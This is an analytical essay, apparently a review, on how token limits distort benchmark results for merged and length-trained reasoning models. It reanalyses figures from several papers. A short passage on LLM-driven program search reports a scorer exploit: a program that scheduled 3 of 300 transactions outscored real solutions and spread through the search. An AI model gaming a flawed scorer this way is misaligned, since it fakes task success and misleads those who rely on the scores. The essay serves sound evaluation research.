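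Luck is unlikely to explain the better results of Evo-L2S. If every problem counts equally, the highlighted 1.5-billion-weight merge beat its parent by 5.5 points over 5,614 problems, several times the standard error. At 7 billion weights, a plain average of the two parents scored 61.5% by this measure, compared with 59.6% for the parent. No search had selected that average, so its gain can't come from picking a lucky winner. An evolved merge with a similar response length also scored 61.5%.

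A merged model's gain on new problems could still come from the token limit. Testing on new problems removes the advantage of a merge that happened to suit the problems used in the search. But if the final test has the same token limit as the search, a merge selected because it finished its answers early will keep that advantage on every new set of problems.

### Choosing problems on which the merges disagree

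The 50 problems in Iacobelli and colleagues' fitness test weren't a random sample. They used ten merges with evenly spaced merge weights from 0 to 1 and scored each problem by how much the ten disagreed about it. If a share p of the merges solves a problem, its score is the entropy

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This score is 1 when half of the merges solve the problem, 0.47 when nine in ten do, and 0 when all or none do. The 50 problems with the highest scores became the fitness test. The reasoning is sound, because a problem that every candidate solves can't help rank them.

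However, a problem can divide the merges for opposite reasons and still have the same entropy. Merges close to the short-answer parent may lack the ability to solve it, or merges close to the long-reasoning parent may run out of tokens.

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 problems, every merge solves 800 and none solves 100. The merges disagree on the other 100, 70 because of differences in ability and 30 because of truncation. Truncation decides 3% of the pool but 30% of the problems on which merges disagree. A small truncation effect on an ordinary benchmark could therefore become a large one in the fitness test. But the share decided by ability also grows tenfold, from 7% to 70%, so the ratio between the two stays the same.

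The balance shifts only if the two kinds of problem divide the merges at different merge weights. Suppose a small share of the short-answer parent brings a response under the limit. Nine of the ten merges then solve the problem, so its entropy is only 0.47 and it probably doesn't rank in the top 50. The selection would then reduce the influence of truncation. If responses become short enough only around a merge weight of 0.5, the selection would favour problems that truncation decides.

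Iacobelli and colleagues' mathematical argument for entropy assumes that a merge solves a problem once its merge weight exceeds some threshold, so problems become solvable as the merge moves towards the weaker parent, which writes shorter answers. Truncation and loops would produce that pattern, while a loss of ability would produce the reverse. But the proof works equally well in either direction, so the assumption isn't evidence of what happened in the search. Their example of merges agreeing and disagreeing on problems uses simulated data, so it isn't evidence of that either.

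They also ran the two-goal search with 50 randomly chosen problems. If choosing by disagreement strongly favoured problems decided by truncation, it should have led to merges with shorter responses than random choice did. The opposite happened at 7 billion weights, where the random problems led only to merges that shortened responses by 73 to 80% and lost 8 to 12 points of accuracy, while the disagreement problems also led to merges close to the parent's accuracy. At 1.5 billion weights, the most accurate merges from the two searches scored about the same, 50.4% with random problems and 50.1% with disagreement problems.

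The 7-billion-weight result may have a simpler cause than truncation. The parent solves about 86% of MATH500 problems, so many candidates will get nearly the same number right on a random sample of 50. When two candidates tie on accuracy, the one with shorter responses dominates, so a candidate stays on the Pareto front only if it solves more problems than every candidate with shorter responses. That is hard when most of the problems are easy for all of them. A search with a small, easy fitness test can therefore favour shorter responses even if none reaches the token limit.

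## Do token limits in training change behaviour in the same way?

A search such as Evo-L2S chooses among finished merges, so its token limit can change which merge is selected but not how any of them behaves. Training instead updates the model's weights according to how its latest responses scored. If a limit makes short responses score higher, the update makes the model more likely to produce them, and the updated model then generates the next batch of responses.

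Training also scores far more responses than a search does. Evo-L2S's search scored about 10,000, while a training run in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* scored about 640,000, with 16 responses to each of roughly 40,000 problems and an update after every 64 problems. A limit can therefore have a larger effect in training. It can teach a model to reach the same answers in fewer tokens, but training under length pressure can also ruin the model.

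### How a limit enters the reward

Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems often uses the same mark as a benchmark for its reward, so under a token limit B

reward = 1 if the answer is correct and L ≤ B, and 0 otherwise

The measured accuracy A(B) is the average of this reward over the training problems, so training can raise A(B) just by making the model finish more of its responses.

A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write several responses to the same problem and compares their rewards:

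advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

The update makes the tokens of responses with a positive advantage more likely and those of responses with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model writes eight responses to one problem. Six would reach the correct answer, but three of those need more than 4,000 tokens. The table shows each response's advantage with no limit and with a 4,000-token limit.

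| Type of response | Number | Advantage without a limit | Advantage with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct within 4,000 tokens | 3 | +0.58 | +1.29 |
| Correct, but longer | 3 | +0.58 | −0.77 |
| Wrong | 2 | −1.73 | −0.77 |

Under a token limit, training discourages long correct responses as strongly as wrong answers, instead of encouraging them. Every token in those responses becomes less likely, including the tokens in sound reasoning.

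This pressure weakens once responses fit within the limit, because correct responses of 500 and 3,900 tokens earn the same reward. If the limit is so tight that no response finishes, all eight rewards are zero, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. That is a good reason to start with a limit that many responses meet and tighten it in rounds.

### Does a limit alone shorten responses?

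*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* used a limit of 4,096 tokens in all its training runs. One run trained Qwen-0.6B with plain GRPO, which has no separate reward for brevity. In tests with an 8,192-token limit, the model's average response fell from 5,890 tokens before training to 4,461 after, and its accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.7% to 42.3%.

The limit probably contributed to the shortening, but a reward for correctness could also shorten responses, because wrong responses tend to be longer. *ShorterBetter* (Yi, Wang and Li, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1-7B's wrong responses were on average 5,910 tokens longer than its correct responses to the same problems, though truncation may account for part of this gap. A run without the 4,096-token limit would have separated the two causes. The responses of the Kimi team's model grew longer during training,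 so a reward for correctness doesn't always shorten them.

A training limit can also fail to shorten responses. When the same researchers applied plain GRPO to Qwen-4B-Instruct, a model without a separate reasoning phase, its accuracy fell from 71.7% to 1.3%. Its average response grew from 3,600 tokens to 8,136, almost the whole test limit, because it repeated the same passages until the software stopped it. They attribute the collapse to applying GRPO to a model already tuned to follow instructions. Once nearly every response fails, the rewards hardly differ, so the limit no longer steers the model towards shorter answers.

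### Softer penalties for long responses

A hard limit treats a response that is one token too long the same as one that would never have finished. A softer penalty grows with the number of tokens over the limit and leaves a long correct response some of its reward.

*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* applies such a penalty to individual tokens. Its method, TokenProbe, first finds the stretches of a response where the model was most confident in its choice of tokens, relative to the rest of that response. It treats these as the core of the reasoning. In the version called RS (reward shaping), each token in a correct response gets its usual advantage plus

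- for a core token: β · α · (relative confidence)
- for any other token: −β · λ · max(0, T − L*) ÷ T

Here T is the response's length, L* is a length budget that shrinks during training, and α, β and λ set the strength of each effect. If the budget is 2,000 tokens, a 3,000-token response gets a third of the full penalty on its non-core tokens and a 4,000-token response gets half. Wrong responses keep their ordinary advantage, so this term never rewards a wrong answer for being short.

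A second version, KL, instead changes the term in GRPO's training objective that normally keeps the model close to its original behaviour. In over-budget responses, it removes this term for non-core tokens and adds a penalty that grows with the excess.

Neither version removes the hard limit of 4,096 tokens. At the start of training, Qwen-4B's responses averaged about 3,700 tokens, so most probably hit the limit. If the responses that finished averaged 2,500 tokens, the limit cut off about three quarters of all responses. The models were therefore trained with both soft penalties and ordinary truncation, so their results don't isolate the effect of the soft penalty.

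*ShorterBetter* rewards closeness to a target length:

reward = α · (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − β · |length − target|

For each problem, the model writes eight responses, and the target is the length of the shortest correct one. If none is correct, the target is their average length. In the main 7-billion-weight run, α was 2 and β was 0.001, so each token away from the target lowered the score by a thousandth of a point.

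Suppose three correct responses have 1,200, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, a wrong one has 600, and the target is 1,200. The correct responses earn 2.0, 1.2 and −0.8, and the wrong one earns −0.6, which is more than the longest correct response earns. A hard limit can't reward a wrong response more than a correct one, because wrong responses earn at most zero and correct ones earn at least zero.

### When shortening goes wrong

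Yi and colleagues changed this reward in three ways to see which parts mattered, using DeepSeek-R1-7B each time.

| Reward for a correct answer | Target length | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Shortest response, right or wrong | Collapsed within 100 steps |
| Kept | Shortest correct response, or the shortest response if all were wrong | Collapsed within 100 steps |
| None | Shortest correct response, or the average if all were wrong | Training continued, with large swings in accuracy |

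The first collapse is unsurprising because that reward did not depend on whether an answer was right. The second is more informative because correct answers still earned the full reward, and the only change was to problems where all eight responses failed. On those problems, training favoured the shortest wrong answer. A likely explanation is a feedback loop in which shorter attempts fail more often, so more problems have eight wrong answers, and each of these pushes responses to become shorter still.

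Training did not break down in the third case, because the target came from correct responses whenever there were any. So correctness can influence training through the choice of target as well as through a direct reward, though Yi and colleagues still recommend the direct reward to protect accuracy.

TokenProbe training could also collapse. In runs with Qwen3-0.6B-Base and DeepScaleR-1.5B, responses shortened steadily for several hundred training steps. After they had shrunk by a factor of about 1.6, they suddenly lengthened to the token limit, accuracy fell to zero and the output became entirely repetitive. The researchers suggest that the models no longer had enough tokens for the intermediate reasoning steps.

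That may be right, but 1.6 isn't a general minimum. Their Qwen-4B runs went from about 3,700 tokens to below 2,000, a factor of at least 1.8, without collapsing. Unstable training could also cause a sudden collapse even if shorter reasoning would have been enough. Such failures matter less in a merge search, which drops candidates that score badly.

### ShorterBetter under a 16,000-token limit

Yi and colleagues trained their 7-billion-weight model with a limit of 5,000 tokens and tested it with a limit of 16,000. They report that the average output length soon fell below the training limit, so the limit mainly affected the early training steps. The table compares the model before and after training.

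| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 36.7% | 53.3% | 11,382 | 5,288 |
| AMC (competition problems) | 66.3% | 75.9% | 7,414 | 2,580 |
| Minerva Math | 40.8% | 44.1% | 5,034 | 1,341 |
| OlympiadBench | 52.0% | 50.7% | 7,762 | 3,410 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning tasks) | 68.3% | 63.1% | 2,126 | 535 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 85.4% | 79.9% | 3,841 | 1,318 |

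The unweighted average across the four mathematics benchmarks rose by 7.1 points after training. Most of that rise came from AIME and AMC, which contain about a tenth of the 1,060 problems. The percentages imply that the model solved about 528 problems before training and 541 after, a gain of only 1.2 points when every problem counts equally.

A limit of 16,000 tokens is ample for the trained model but not always for the original. If the original's finished AIME responses averaged 7,000 tokens, about half of its responses were cut off. These cutoffs could easily explain the five extra problems the trained model solved. On OlympiadBench, the original scored slightly higher even though it probably lost more correct answers to the limit, so the trained model's plateau accuracy there is probably more than 1.3 points lower.

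The token limit cannot explain all of the 5.2-point loss on BIG-Bench Hard. The trained model's responses averaged only 535 tokens, so at most 3.3% of them could have reached the limit, and at least 1.9 points of the loss must have another cause. Training included mathematics but not these tasks, yet the model also answered them more briefly, which apparently lowered its accuracy.

To see what the model had stopped writing, Yi and colleagues also used a Gemini model to find where the correct answer first appeared in responses to problems that both versions had solved. After training, the share of text that followed this point was 15 to 20 percentage points smaller on four mathematics benchmarks. The model had at least partly learned to stop sooner after finding an answer, which it can't learn from a hard cutoff at test time.

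### Cutting an unchanged model at the same length

If training only made a model stop early, cutting off the original model's responses should work about as well. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* tested this with Qwen-4B. The table also includes two other results for the original model from elsewhere in the paper.

| Model | Test limit | Average tokens | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | AMC | OlympiadBench | Average accuracy |
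|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2,048 | 2,018 | 10.0% | 59.0% | 32.5% | 26.2% | 31.9% |
| Unchanged | 8,192 | 6,132 | 30.0% | 92.0% | 72.3% | 55.4% | 62.4% |
| Trained (KL) | 8,192 | 1,886 | 33.3% | 88.2% | 66.3% | 56.1% | 61.0% |
| Trained (RS) | 8,192 | 2,026 | 30.0% | 90.2% | 71.1% | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Unchanged | Above 8,192 | 8,728 | 60.0% | 95.8% | 84.3% | 68.4% | 77.1% |
| Unchanged, reasoning off | Not stated | 1,943 | 20.0% | 85.0% | 57.8% | 49.0% | 53.0% |

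Cutting off the unchanged model's responses at 2,048 tokens halved its accuracy. The trained versions used about as many tokens on average and scored roughly 30 points higher, so they had learned to reach answers in less text. This is good evidence that training changed the content of the responses as well as their length.

The 30-point gap overstates the change, though, because the trained models could use up to 8,192 tokens per problem, while the unchanged model was limited to 2,048. Both trained models averaged more than 2,048 tokens on AIME, so some of their responses must have exceeded that limit. Running them at 2,048 tokens would have been a fairer test. Switching off the unchanged model's long reasoning is also a much better way to save tokens than cutting it short. With long reasoning off and no training, the model scored 53.0% using 1,943 tokens, 8 to 9 points below the trained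 models.

The comparison at 8,192 tokens has the opposite problem, because that limit cut off some of the unchanged model's responses. In another test, the same model scored 77.1% and its AIME score doubled. It averaged 8,728 tokens in that test, so the limit must have been higher. The settings may have differed in other ways too, but truncation is the obvious explanation for most of the 14.7-point rise.

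The trained models might also improve with more tokens, but probably not by that much. If the RS version's finished responses averaged 1,500 tokens, about 8% of its responses hit the limit. Even if all of those would have been correct, its accuracy would reach only about 70%. Training therefore seems to have kept most, but not all, of the model's problem-solving ability. This loss doesn't show in the near-tie between 62.3% and 62.4% because the limit lowered the unchanged model's score.

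It is less clear whether RS training improved the 8-billion-weight model's ability. Training raised accuracy from 61.9% to 68.3% under the 8,192-token limit, but the unchanged model scored 72.5% in a test where it averaged 9,244 tokens. The trained model averaged 2,313 tokens, so up to 28% of its responses could have hit the 8,192-token limit. With more tokens, it might overtake the unchanged model or remain behind.

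One AIME problem, whose answer was 117, shows how the limit can decide such a comparison. The KL-trained 8-billion-weight model gave the correct answer after 1,897 tokens. The unchanged model also calculated 117, but it kept checking its work and hit the limit while writing its conclusion. Its output ended "answer is 11", and the marking program found no valid answer.

Limits also affect the paper's comparison with larger models. The KL-trained 8-billion-weight model scored 62.7%, compared with 54.4% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had been prompted to think for at most 2,048 tokens. With an 8K limit, Gemini scored 88.0% and used only 2,581 tokens on average.

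On subjects outside mathematics, the trained Qwen-4B models improved on some tests and got worse on others. On graduate-level science questions (GPQA), accuracy rose from 32.8% to 49.5% with KL training. The unchanged model had averaged 6,457 tokens there, so truncation could explain the whole gain. But on logic problems from the US law school admission test, accuracy fell from 61.7% to 50.4% with KL and to 43.9% with RS. The unchanged model scored higher even though it averaged 5,907 tokens on those problems and the limit probably cut off more of its answers. The trained models had learned to write shorter answers on mathematics, and they also did so on these problems, which seem to need longer working.

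### What happens when selection charges for tokens

Repeated selection can also change behaviour without training. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran populations of 20 agents that answered multiplication and subtraction problems with five-digit numbers. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its weights unchanged, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that come before each problem.

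Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents paid one unit per output token. In another, tokens were free but a wrong answer cost 500. When an agent went bankrupt, the model wrote a prompt for its replacement by varying the prompts of the most profitable survivors. The table gives averages over ten runs of 25 rounds.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens, first to last round |
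|---|---|---|
| Charge for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents. Prompts that told the model to work step by step produced longer and more accurate responses, while prompts such as "You are a silent calculator" produced short guesses. Penalising token use therefore lowered accuracy, although the penalty did not depend on whether answers were correct.

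Accuracy also rose in the condition without selection, from 38% to 67%. That change wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but rewriting a prompt may tend to make it more elaborate, and this drift could account for some of the improvement under fines. It can't explain why accuracy fell under the token charge, because that change went against the drift.

The market resembles *ShorterBetter*'s first ablation more than it resembles training with a hard limit. The market's token charge rewarded short wrong answers, whereas a hard limit rewards a response only if it is correct and finished. The 0.82 correlation also comes from one model doing arithmetic with its separate reasoning mode off. Among the reasoning models in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, longer responses were less often correct (correlations of −0.59 to −0.74), partly because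 hard problems take longer and cause more mistakes.

These correlations measure different things. Pilgrim and colleagues varied how much working the instructions encouraged, while the negative figures compare responses whose length was left to the model. Pressure for brevity is likely to do the most harm when a model already writes only the steps it needs, and the least when it keeps checking a finished answer.

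### How selection spreads a flaw in the score

Searches that write computer programs show what can happen when the score is flawed. A language model edits programs, a scorer ranks them, and the best become the starting point for further edits. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) reviewed 600 such runs on five tasks.

One task was to schedule 300 database transactions as efficiently as possible. The winning program scheduled only three, but the scorer accepted it and gave it about five times the baseline score. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit because the search repeatedly selected programs with that exploit for new edits. When Oved and colleagues counted only programs that scheduled every transaction, the search method's advantage over independently written programs fell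 from 5.06 times to 1.02 times. They dropped three scheduling runs because all the top programs used the exploit.

A merge that wins by finishing within a token limit is a much milder case, because it does give more correct answers under that limit. But both kinds of search keep whatever scores well, so a flaw that affects a few candidates at first can later dominate the results.

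## When is a shorter answer a real improvement?

Whether a merge that wins by finishing early is a better model depends on what its score is meant to estimate.

If the claim is about ability, such as "merging improves reasoning", the score should estimate plateau accuracy. Someone who will run the model with 1,000 tokens per answer needs its accuracy at 1,000 tokens. People who can still choose their limit, or whose limit differs from the tester's, need the whole curve of accuracy against tokens.

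There is a good case for rewarding models that finish early, because tokens cost money and take time to generate. A response that reaches the limit costs as much as the longest permitted answer but gives the user nothing. Unfinished papers in timed school exams also get lower grades, but exam candidates can see the clock, whereas most test prompts don't include the token limit.

A limit on each response is also a poor substitute for a budget, because someone who pays by the token mostly cares about the average length. If a model writes 500 tokens on each of nine problems and 15,500 on the tenth, it averages 2,000. A 2,000-token limit would cut off the tenth answer, even though the ten answers together stay within an average budget of 2,000.

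So an accuracy gain at one token limit supports a claim about that limit. A merged model can solve more problems within 10,000 tokens, which is useful, even if it doesn't reason better.

### Two pairs of models, with and without a limit

In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues tested 53 models on 14 elementary tasks, such as adding a list of numbers or finding its median. They included two pairs of Microsoft models, each with an ordinary version and one trained to reason at length. None of these models is a merge, but the pairs show how much the choice of target matters.

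| Model | Average tokens, no set limit | Accuracy, no set limit | Accuracy at 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 379 | 78.92% | Not tested |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 6,066 | 72.23% | 53.48% |
| Phi-4-mini | 292 | 54.55% | Not tested |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 3,172 | 70.16% | 40.52% |

Phi-4 leads Phi-4-reasoning by 6.7 points when both models have enough tokens to finish their answers. If Phi-4 would score the same with a 1,024-token limit, the limit increases its measured lead to about 25 points, almost four times as large. Phi-4 might lose a few answers at that limit, but probably not many, because its responses are short.

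Phi-4-mini leads its reasoning version because of the token limit. It is up to 14 points ahead at 1,024 tokens, but 15.6 points behind when the limit leaves room to finish. On these tasks, Phi-4 is the better choice whichever target we pick, while the choice between the two smaller models depends on the limit.

The scores at 1,024 tokens also depend heavily on how responses are marked. Phi-4-reasoning averaged 1,013.5 tokens in that test, so the limit almost certainly cut off most of its responses, yet more than half of its answers were marked correct. The marking program looks for a boxed answer, then for phrases such as "the answer is", and finally for a plausible number in the last lines, so it can find a right answer in an unfinished response. The published algorithm counts responses with no readable answer as wrong, but an appendix mentions a decision to exclude them, so it is unclear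 which rule was used. If all unfinished responses had been marked wrong, Phi-4's lead would probably be much larger than 25 points.

The 6.7-point lead may be slightly overstated. Srivastava and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1, and low temperatures make reasoning models more likely to loop. But in a sample of long responses they read, only 3% of Phi-4-reasoning's had failed to stop properly, so loops probably don't explain the whole lead. The reported standard deviations are about 3 points per model, so the lead is less precise than one might expect from 42,000 problems.

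Even two points on a curve of accuracy against token use let a user estimate the tradeoff. Phi-4-mini-reasoning writes 2,880 more tokens per problem than Phi-4-mini and solves 15.6 more problems per hundred, so each additional correct answer takes about 18,000 more tokens. That may be worthwhile for a tax calculation but not for a quiz app.

Combining accuracy and length into one number hides this choice. Srivastava and colleagues propose an "Overthinking Score", the harmonic mean of accuracy and token efficiency, where efficiency runs from 1 for the shortest result in the comparison to 0 for the longest. Phi-4-mini scores 0.697 and Phi-4-mini-reasoning scores 0.646, even though the reasoning model is 15.6 points more accurate. A user who cares more about correct answers would reverse that ranking.

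They also suggest a general formula for the curve:

A(b) = A_max · (1 − e^(−b/τ)) + ε(b)

Here b is the token budget, τ is about 1,000 tokens, and ε(b) allows for errors that build up in long responses. Without the last term, a model should reach 64% of its best accuracy at 1,024 tokens. Phi-4-reasoning reached 74% of its best and Qwen3-14B reached 41%, so each model still needs to be measured.

### Merges that beat the long-reasoning parent

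In *The Thinking Spectrum*, Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring a whole curve than most merging papers do, but they varied the merge weight rather than the token limit. They merged the "Thinking" and "Instruct" versions of two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. The tests included AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 and HMMT25, a harder set from a Harvard–MIT tournament.

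For both pairs of parents, plain averaging produced a merged model that was more accurate and briefer than its long-reasoning parent, at a merge weight of 0.2 for the 4-billion-weight pair and 0.3 for the 30-billion-weight pair. There was reason to expect the merges to fail, because the parents' weights were much further apart than in two earlier successful merges. The distance between them was 7.9% of the size of the short-answer parent's weights for the smaller pair and 3.8% for the larger, compared with about 0.6% in the earlier merges.

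As the long-reasoning parent's share grew, both accuracy and length rose slowly at first, then jumped when the merge weight fell from about 0.4 to 0.3. Lan and colleagues repeated this part of the sweep in steps of 0.01, with 20 runs at each step. For the larger pair, most of the AIME 2024 gain came between merge weights of 0.40 and 0.37, and most of the AIME 2025 gain between 0.39 and 0.35. HMMT25 scores started to improve significantly only at about 0.31.

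Truncation can't have produced this jump, because responses got longer as accuracy rose. A token limit would have held the scores back.

The last stretch of the curve, from the winning merges to the unmerged parent, is harder to interpret. Responses keep getting longer while accuracy slips, which is what a token limit would cause. Lan and colleagues don't state their limit. Qwen's sample code for the 4-billion-weight parent allows 32,768 new tokens, but the study may have used a different limit.

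In *QA-Merging*, Zhong, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested what appears to be the same 4-billion-weight parent. It averaged 20,469 tokens on AIME 2024 and 23,912 on AIME 2025, and scored 83.1% and 80.3%. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, those averages would allow up to 62% and 73% of responses to hit the limit. The accuracy gives a tighter bound, because a correct response has normally finished. At most 17% and 20% of responses could have been both unfinished and marked wrong. That is still enough to explain a gain of several points, so we can't tell from the published results whether these merges have a higher plateau than their parent.

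Lan and colleagues suggest instead that merging approximates an earlier stage of the training that turns a short-answer model into a long-reasoning one. The long-reasoning parent may be "over-trained" for these benchmarks, meaning that its accuracy stopped improving partway through training and the rest mainly made its responses longer. Merging would then undo the unnecessary part. They acknowledge that Qwen's actual training was different and that the idea has no rigorous mathematical basis yet.

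The over-training hypothesis explains equal accuracy better than higher accuracy. If later training only made answers longer, undoing it should give the same accuracy with fewer tokens. For the merge to score higher, later training must have lowered accuracy, or something else must have helped the merge. Truncation could have helped, and so could chance, because Lan and colleagues singled out these merge weights after seeing the results of many. Over-training and truncation could also both have contributed.

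The improvement probably doesn't extend to every benchmark. The highlighted 30-billion-parameter merge uses a merge weight of 0.3, where HMMT25 scores had only just started to improve. A merge weight that looks ideal on AIME may sacrifice a lot of accuracy on harder problems.

The merging method seems to matter less than the merge weight. Lan and colleagues found similar trade-offs between accuracy and length across seven published methods and three arbitrary ones they made up, such as copying over only the weights that differ most. *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026; not the team behind the early Qwen merges) reports that a plain weighted average with a well-chosen merge weight beat more sophisticated methods on both accuracy and efficiency. It also describes three stages of behaviour as the merge weight changes.

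Comparing two methods at one setting each can therefore be misleading, because they may be at different points on much the same curve. A merge that beats other merges also doesn't necessarily beat its long-reasoning parent.

### A 0.6-point gain with 70.5% fewer tokens

QA-Merging is designed to make a merged model reason at length only when a problem needs it. Zhong and colleagues sampled 12 responses from each parent model to 128 questions and labelled each question with the parent that was right more often, or the briefer one if they tied. They then tuned the merge in the layers where the parents' internal signals differ most, so that the merged model's signals would resemble those of the parent chosen for each question. They applied a simpler correction to the remaining layers.

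The 1.5-billion-weight merged model averaged 44.9% over seven benchmarks, compared with 44.3% for its long-reasoning parent. Its responses averaged 2,404 tokens, while the parent's averaged 8,162.

| Benchmark | Parent's accuracy | Merge's accuracy | Change | Parent's tokens | Merge's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.0% | 85.2% | +6.2 | 978 | 722 |
| MATH500 | 80.6% | 76.3% | −4.3 | 3,741 | 1,761 |
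| Minerva Math | 30.7% | 36.0% | +5.3 | 4,948 | 1,861 |
| OlympiadBench | 30.4% | 41.2% | +10.8 | 7,389 | 2,895 |
| AIME 2024 | 29.2% | 26.7% | −2.5 | 17,465 | 4,018 |
| AIME 2025 | 25.6% | 20.0% | −5.6 | 13,118 | 3,259 |
| GPQA Diamond | 34.5% | 28.8% | −5.7 | 9,492 | 2,314 |

The small average gain combines three sizeable gains and four losses, and it depends on how we average. If every problem counts equally, the merge gains about 4.4 points and saves about 60% of the tokens. The two AIME sets contain 2% of the problems but account for more than half of the parent's reported average length.

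Part of the merged model's 6.2-point gain on GSM8K can't come from avoiding truncation if the parent had the same token limit there as on AIME 2024. Zhong and colleagues don't state a limit, but the parent's responses averaged 17,465 tokens on AIME 2024, so the limit must have been at least that high. Its GSM8K responses averaged 978 tokens, so at most 978 ÷ 17,465 = 5.6% of them could have hit the limit. Avoiding truncation could therefore explain at most 5.6 of the 6.2 points.

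Shorter responses may have had little to do with that gain. In the same table, a plain average of the two parents scored 84.5% on GSM8K with 974 tokens per response, almost exactly the parent's length. The averaged model and the parent could still have different mixes of short and very long responses, but something other than generally shorter responses seems to have helped. On OlympiadBench, up to 42% of the parent's responses could have hit a limit of 17,465 tokens, which is easily enough to explain the largest gain in the table.

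The size of the token saving is also doubtful, because the parent and the merges may have had different limits. On AIME 2024, 12 of the 13 alternatives to the parent averaged between 3,448 and 4,097 tokens, even though their accuracy ranged from 3.3% to 26.7%. One of them, which relied only on a prompt asking for brief notes, gave slightly longer responses than the parent on GSM8K but 78% shorter ones on AIME 2024. A limit of around 4,096 tokens would produce this pattern, but it can't have applied to every test, since a few averages on other benchmarks are higher, including one of 5,535.

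The parent's score of 29.2% on AIME 2024 is another hint that it was tested separately. Zhong and colleagues say they averaged five runs, but neither five nor three runs on 30 problems can average 29.2%. The AIME 2024 scores of all 13 alternatives fit an average of three runs. If the alternatives did run under a lower token limit, the table understates the merge's accuracy on hard problems and overstates how much shorter its natural responses are.

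The AIME 2024 result has a further problem, because some of the 128 tuning questions came from that set. QA-Merging scored 26.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 17.8% for plain averaging. Both scored 20.0% on AIME 2025, which Zhong and colleagues didn't use for tuning. Each set has 30 problems, so the lead could have disappeared by chance, but we would also expect it to disappear if tuning on test questions had helped.

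The 4-billion-weight merge used 48.5% fewer tokens than its parent and scored 76.4%, compared with the parent's 79.3%. It stayed within about a point of the parent on five benchmarks but lost 7.5 points on AIME 2024 and 12.5 on AIME 2025. The method is meant to preserve long reasoning on hard problems, but it shortened responses by 59% on AIME 2024 and only 29% on the easier GSM8K. For someone with mostly easy or moderate problems, the merge still looks like a real improvement, because it is nearly as accurate and uses much less computation.

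### Do long answers cause mistakes?

Many papers argue for brief reasoning by saying that "overthinking" makes models less accurate as well as slower. If extra reasoning does cause mistakes, shortening it should raise plateau accuracy, and a merge's gain would be real. The usual evidence is that wrong answers tend to be longer than correct ones. This is true in many tests, but difficulty alone can produce the pattern, because harder questions can lead to both longer answers and more mistakes.

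Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 easy problems and 30 of 100 hard ones, and always uses 500 tokens on an easy problem and 4,000 on a hard one. Its 120 correct answers average 1,375 tokens and its 80 wrong ones about 3,560. Wrong answers are 2.6 times as long, although length has no effect on accuracy in this example.

Comparing responses to the same problem removes this effect but leaves others. A mistake may produce results that don't fit, which can lead the model to keep searching and make the response longer. Loops and truncation also add very long responses that are marked wrong.

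A better test is to make the same model write less and check whether it gets more answers right. Srivastava and colleagues did this by instructing Phi-4-reasoning to answer in as few tokens as possible and give no explanation. Its responses shrank from 6,066 tokens to 2,235, and its accuracy fell from 72.2% to 68.3%. Accuracy also fell in the other three models they tested this way. If most of the extra text had been causing mistakes, accuracy should have risen.

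This doesn't rule out some harm from long reasoning, because a ban on explanation removes useful steps along with useless ones. The extra text could help on balance and still make some answers wrong. Settings that control how much a model reasons are a less drastic test, and they show little sign of harm either. OpenAI's o3 scored 97% at low, medium and high effort. GPT-5-nano rose from 52% at minimal effort to 93% at low and 96% at high.

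Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90% with a reasoning budget of 128 tokens but only 71% with 12,979. A formatting problem seems a more likely cause of this drop than overthinking. Accuracy recovered to 89% at higher budgets, and the share of answers that followed the required format dropped and recovered at about the same points.

Long reasoning can go wrong. Srivastava and colleagues describe a problem on which Phi-4-reasoning went off track while checking its work and gave a wrong answer. They also found that 18% of the model's long responses mainly went back and forth, contradicting earlier results. But contradictions don't always lead to mistakes. In their example, o3-mini found the largest of five numbers, went back and forth over the result for more than a thousand tokens and then gave the right answer.

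The comparison between Phi-4 and Phi-4-reasoning can't answer the question, because the extra training changed more than response length. We can infer little from that comparison, since similar training in the smaller pair made responses 11 times as long and raised accuracy by 15.6 points.

Changing the merge weight also changes length, knowledge and formatting habits all at once, so a brief and accurate merge doesn't show that brevity made it accurate. In *Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation*, Feng, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) provide a clear case where the other parent's knowledge mattered. They trained reasoning models on solutions in the programming language Rust, without any reasoning text, and merged the results with the original models. They chose the largest merge weight at which the model still reasoned on every calibration problem,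 so accuracy did not affect the choice.

The merged version of Apriel, a model with 15 billion weights, solved 66.5% of the Rust test problems, compared with 62.8% for the original and 63.6% for the trained version. The merged version still reasoned before every answer, so it didn't gain by skipping reasoning, though it may have reasoned more briefly.

DeepSeek-R1-7B is the long-reasoning parent in many merging papers. After it trained on thousands of Rust solutions, it skipped its reasoning in more than a third of its answers, and its score rose from 30.6% to 50.1%. The higher score doesn't show that overthinking caused the original result, because the model may have improved by learning from the Rust solutions.

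## How can fitting the token limit be detected?

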